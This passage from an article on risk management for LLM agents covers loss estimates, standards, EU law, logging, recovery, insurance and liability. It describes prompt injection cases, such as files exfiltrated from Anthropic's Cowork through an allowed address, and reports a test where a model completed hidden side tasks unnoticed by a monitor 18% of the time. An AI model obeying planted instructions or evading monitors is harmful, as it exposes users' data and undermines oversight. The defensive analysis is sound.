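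One attack may also work on every customer of the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies use the invoice agent, each with the same 0.2% daily risk. If their incidents are independent, about two companies a day lose $500,000 each. If instead any attack that works on one works on all of them, most days pass without a loss, but about one day in 500 costs them $500 million together. The total loss averages $1 million a day in both cases, and each company's expected loss is the same. But the second case is much more dangerous for the supplier and any insurer, and the companies will all need help on the same day.

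Finally, the average loss may depend mostly on incidents the company has never experienced. Suppose that 99 incidents in 100 cost $100,000 each and the other costs $40.1 million. The average is still $500,000, but the rare incident accounts for 80% of it. At 0.73 incidents a year, the company would wait 137 years on average for that incident. An average calculated from its own records would almost certainly be $100,000, a fifth of the true figure.

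Public incident records have a similar problem. In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its top ten risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection again first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked risks only by recorded incidents. OWASP says that security teams work hard to stop injections, so few successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if specialists overestimated the risk. Misinformation, which includes hallucination, is among the leading risks by number of incidents but ranks only seventh.

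The calculation is useful despite these problems. The estimate of $365,000 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but a company can learn from it that a cap on losses helps more than a modest improvement in the model. The company should repeat the calculation with pessimistic figures and check whether its choice of safeguards changes.

### What ETSI, OWASP and NIST ask for

ETSI, a European standards body, has issued a standard for AI security. *A world first* (ETSI, 2026) describes it as the first global one to cover a system's whole life. The current version is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

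The standard follows the same cycle as the invoice example. Organisations have to keep an inventory of their AI systems and the connections between them, analyse threats, and give each system only the permissions it needs. They choose safeguards based on cost and their own tolerance for risk. ETSI sets no maximum level of risk, so two companies could reach opposite decisions about the same agent and both comply. It also acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems" even with safeguards. If a developer can't resolve a threat, it has to tell the company that runs the system, and that company has to tell its users.

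The ETSI standard only recommends some important measures, which it marks with "should" instead of "shall". It requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends analysing the logs. It also requires testing before deployment, but only recommends using independent testers. A company could therefore meet the requirements with logs that nobody reads and tests that its own staff designed.

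OWASP's list is a guide to priorities, not a set of requirements. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full ranking, in which supply-chain risks come fourth and data and model poisoning fifth. Excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task needs, rose from sixth to third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by OWASP (2026), says this is where expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly. OWASP advises designers to assume attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and to restrict what the model can do and where its output can go. It has also taken over the Agent Control Standard, which is meant to help companies enforce such limits while an agent runs.

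The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still writing much of its guidance. In NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), staff described a four-step method for choosing safeguards. An organisation describes how it will use the AI system, assesses the risks, identifies what its existing controls miss, and adapts those controls. The method assumes that the organisation has already stated how much risk it will tolerate. This is sensible, because an organisation that sets its limit after estimating the risk can always choose a limit just above the estimate.

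NIST expects most of the controls to resemble those for other software. It plans separate volumes for generative AI and for agents, and according to an outline that NIST (2026) published in January, the series will be final in 2027. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft by five researchers from NIST and elsewhere, classifies attacks and ways of managing their consequences. It is open for comment until 18 December 2026. NIST says the new edition focuses on attacks on agents. (The draft calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence", because a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use that term.)

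NIST staff and a co-author from the research organisation MITRE also published ten principles for agents' identities on 27 October. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them. Under these principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. NIST acknowledges that current technology doesn't fully meet every principle.

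A company can act before the documents are final. Lawyers Farmer and Abutouq list steps that follow from another NIST draft, including updating inventories, adding AI-specific threats to risk assessments and reviewing the company's risk tolerance more often.

### What EU law requires of suppliers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and hardware sold in the EU, along with the remote data processing that belongs to a product. The Act applies in full from 11 December 2027, according to CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026.

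A manufacturer now has to report any vulnerability in its product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting the product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, it must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a full notification within 72 hours. A final report on an exploited vulnerability is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on a severe incident is due within a month.

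According to TechTarget, severe incidents include those in which someone introduces malicious code into a product. An attack like the one on Cline's npm package seems to fit, if the product is within the Act's scope. EchoLeak was a specific prompt injection flaw that Microsoft could fix, but it is less clear whether a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions counts as a vulnerability. An ordinary hallucination involves no attacker, so it is not an exploited vulnerability.

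Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the reporting period can begin when a customer complaint or a news report makes the manufacturer aware. The duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* says manufacturers are responsible for handling vulnerabilities throughout a product's operational life, but Addleshaw Goddard, citing the Commission's guidance of July 2026, says the duty to handle them ends with the support period. A customer may therefore be using a product whose flaws the manufacturer must still report but no longer has to fix.

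Much of the software in these products comes from open-source projects. The Act calls the organisations that support such projects "stewards". They must report only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their work. ETSI notes that a deployer can become a provider by changing the system. The strictest security duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applications. The provider of a CV-screening system will have to make it resistant to outsiders' attempts to manipulate its output, including through instructions hidden in a CV. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved the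 start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

So in late 2026, these two laws mainly require the supplier of an ordinary business agent to report attacks. Most of the rules on preventing attacks apply only from December 2027.

### Noticing an attack

In the invoice example, each day an attack goes unnoticed could add another loss. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes and every tool it calls. He pays particular attention to failed tool calls, because an attacker will usually need several attempts to get an injection right. If the invoice agent suddenly tries to open files it has no permission to read, someone should investigate even if nothing was stolen.

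This warning may never come if the attacker has practised on another copy of a widely sold agent, so the company should also look for unusual actions that succeed, such as a first payment to a new account.

The agent should not be able to edit its own log, because a hijacked agent could delete evidence of the attack. It should also have its own account, because investigators can't easily distinguish its actions from an employee's if both use the same login.

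Detailed logs create their own risks. A complete record of what the agent reads will contain customers' data and perhaps passwords, so it needs at least as much protection as the mailbox. The log of an attack also contains the injected text, so any model that an analyst asks to summarise the log should have no tools that an attacker could use.

Automated monitoring misses some harmful actions. In the SHADE-Arena test, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking completed suspicious side tasks without alerting a monitor 18% of the time, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic concluded that a model with hidden goals would very probably be caught. That is reasonable for a model that has to misbehave repeatedly, since five independent attempts would all escape notice only about 0.02% of the time. But an attacker who has hijacked an agent may need only one successful action. The test also didn't involve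 an outside attacker, so the 18% is only a rough guide to how often a monitor would miss a hijacking.

### Replacing credentials and undoing changes

After an attack, the company has to assume that the attacker copied every password and key the agent could read. The inventory shows which ones to replace. The attacks on Trivy and Cline both continued because the maintainers missed a working key, so the company should also test that the service refuses each old key. This is easier if the keys are kept in a dedicated store. NIST's staff advise against putting them in code, prompts or configuration files, where copies are easily forgotten.

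NIST's working notes also describe security agents that can withdraw keys, end sessions and lock accounts automatically. Such agents could stop a theft within seconds, while a person might take hours. However, a false alarm would stop legitimate work, and an attacker who learned how to cause false alarms could keep shutting the company out of its own systems. An automatic response is therefore safest when it is easy to reverse, such as suspending payments until a person checks them.

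ETSI requires organisations to write and test incident and recovery plans, and recommends being able to restore "a known good state". For ordinary software, that can mean reinstalling an earlier version. An agent's behaviour also depends on its model, instructions, tool descriptions and stored notes, so an organisation needs dated copies of all of these. If an injection entered the agent's notes three weeks before anyone noticed it, restoring last week's copy will restore the injection too.

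Restoring an earlier model helps only if its developer trained it without the poisoned text. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It requires them to document where their public training data came from and how they obtained and used it, and recommends recording each page's address and the time of collection. When someone reports a poisoned website, a developer with these records can check whether the training data included it.

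Some effects are impossible to undo. A company may recover a payment if it acts quickly, but it can't take back a leaked document once a stranger has read it. This is a reason to spend more on prevention for agents that handle secrets than for agents that only edit files with backups.

### What insurance can cover

Insurance is most useful for losses that are hard to budget for because they are rare, but large enough to bankrupt a company. In the example with the $40.1 million incident, the company could pay the $100,000 losses itself and insure against the larger one. The premium would exceed the expected cost of about $290,000 a year, since the insurer has expenses and wants a profit, but the company might reasonably prefer a known cost to a small chance of bankruptcy. Insurance doesn't prevent an attack, though an insurer may require certain safeguards before it agrees to pay.

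An insurer can offer this coverage cheaply only if its customers' losses are mostly independent. If 1,000 customers use the same agent, the insurer might have to pay all of them on the same day. It could limit its total payout or exclude attacks that affect many customers at once, but those may be the attacks a customer most wants to insure against.

An insurance policy that covers only unauthorised access might not apply when a hijacked agent pays a false invoice, because the agent uses its own valid login. A company should ask its insurer about this case before relying on the policy, and should leave the insurance out of its calculation if the answer is unclear.

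### The comparison with phishing

Many security specialists consider some remaining risk normal. Companies have never eliminated phishing, in which a message tricks someone into revealing a password or paying a fraudster. They still use email, and they limit the damage by requiring a second login step and checking large payments. Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list, similarly recommends assuming that AI systems will sometimes "fail or be fooled" and enforcing limits on what they can do.

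On this view, the company should compare the invoice agent with the clerk who would otherwise pay the invoices, rather than with a perfect system. If the company loses $50,000 a year to fraudsters who deceive its clerks, an agent with an expected loss of $14,600 is an improvement.

The comparison is fair, but two differences make the agent's risk harder to accept. A trick that fools one copy of an agent may fool every copy, whereas a trick that fools one clerk may not fool the next. Companies also have much more experience with losses from phishing than with losses from hijacked agents, so the $14,600 is much less certain than the $50,000. The precedent shows that a company can accept some residual risk, but not that any particular agent's risk is low enough.

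### Who should pay for a successful attack

Critics answer that suppliers can use talk of managing risk to sell insecure products and leave customers with the losses. Willison made part of this argument about Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for people who aren't programmers. He did not think it was fair of Anthropic to tell ordinary users to watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection.

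Days after Cowork's launch, the security company PromptArmor showed how an attack could succeed without the user approving anything, according to VentureBeat. The user had connected a folder of confidential files, where the attacker had placed a document containing hidden instructions. Claude sent files out through Anthropic's web address, which the product's sandbox allowed. A user could hardly have anticipated this, but Anthropic had chosen to allow the address and could change that rule for everyone. If suppliers had to pay for such losses, they would have a stronger reason to find these gaps before selling the product.

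The case for making suppliers liable is weaker when the customer created the danger. A supplier can't know that a customer will connect the agent to a bank account without a payment limit, or combine it with another company's browser tool. A sensible division would make suppliers responsible for flaws in the limits they advertise and for misleading claims about resistance to attacks, and customers responsible for the permissions they grant.

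Liability could also discourage openness. Anthropic has published more detailed attack success rates than its competitors, and a customer's lawyers could use those figures to show that the company knew its product might fail. Lawmakers would have to make sure that suppliers don't benefit from skipping tests, for example by treating a lack of published tests as evidence against them.

### When a company should wait

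David C writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs". ETSI requires organisations to document security risks while they are still deciding whether to create a system. Deciding not to deploy is therefore an ordinary outcome of risk management, although a company that has already paid for an agent may be reluctant to consider it.

The company can't make this decision on expected loss alone. Suppose it has $5 million in reserve, with no cap and no insurance. The $40.1 million incident would bankrupt it, and the chance of that is only 0.73% a year but about 7% over ten years. Even if the agent saved far more than the expected loss, the owners might reasonably refuse that risk.

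The case for delaying deployment is strongest when the harm could be severe and irreversible, especially if no fixed rule can separate harmful actions from useful ones. For example, an agent might send medical records to whichever doctor an email names. A patient can't regain their privacy after a leak, and a rule against sending records to new addresses would also block legitimate requests.

Waiting has drawbacks too, because the records may reach doctors late and the staff who send them also make mistakes. The hospital could let the agent find the records and prepare each message, while ordinary code allows it to send them only to doctors already registered as treating the patient. Requests from anyone else would go to a member of staff, who would check them by calling a number from the hospital's directory rather than one in the email.
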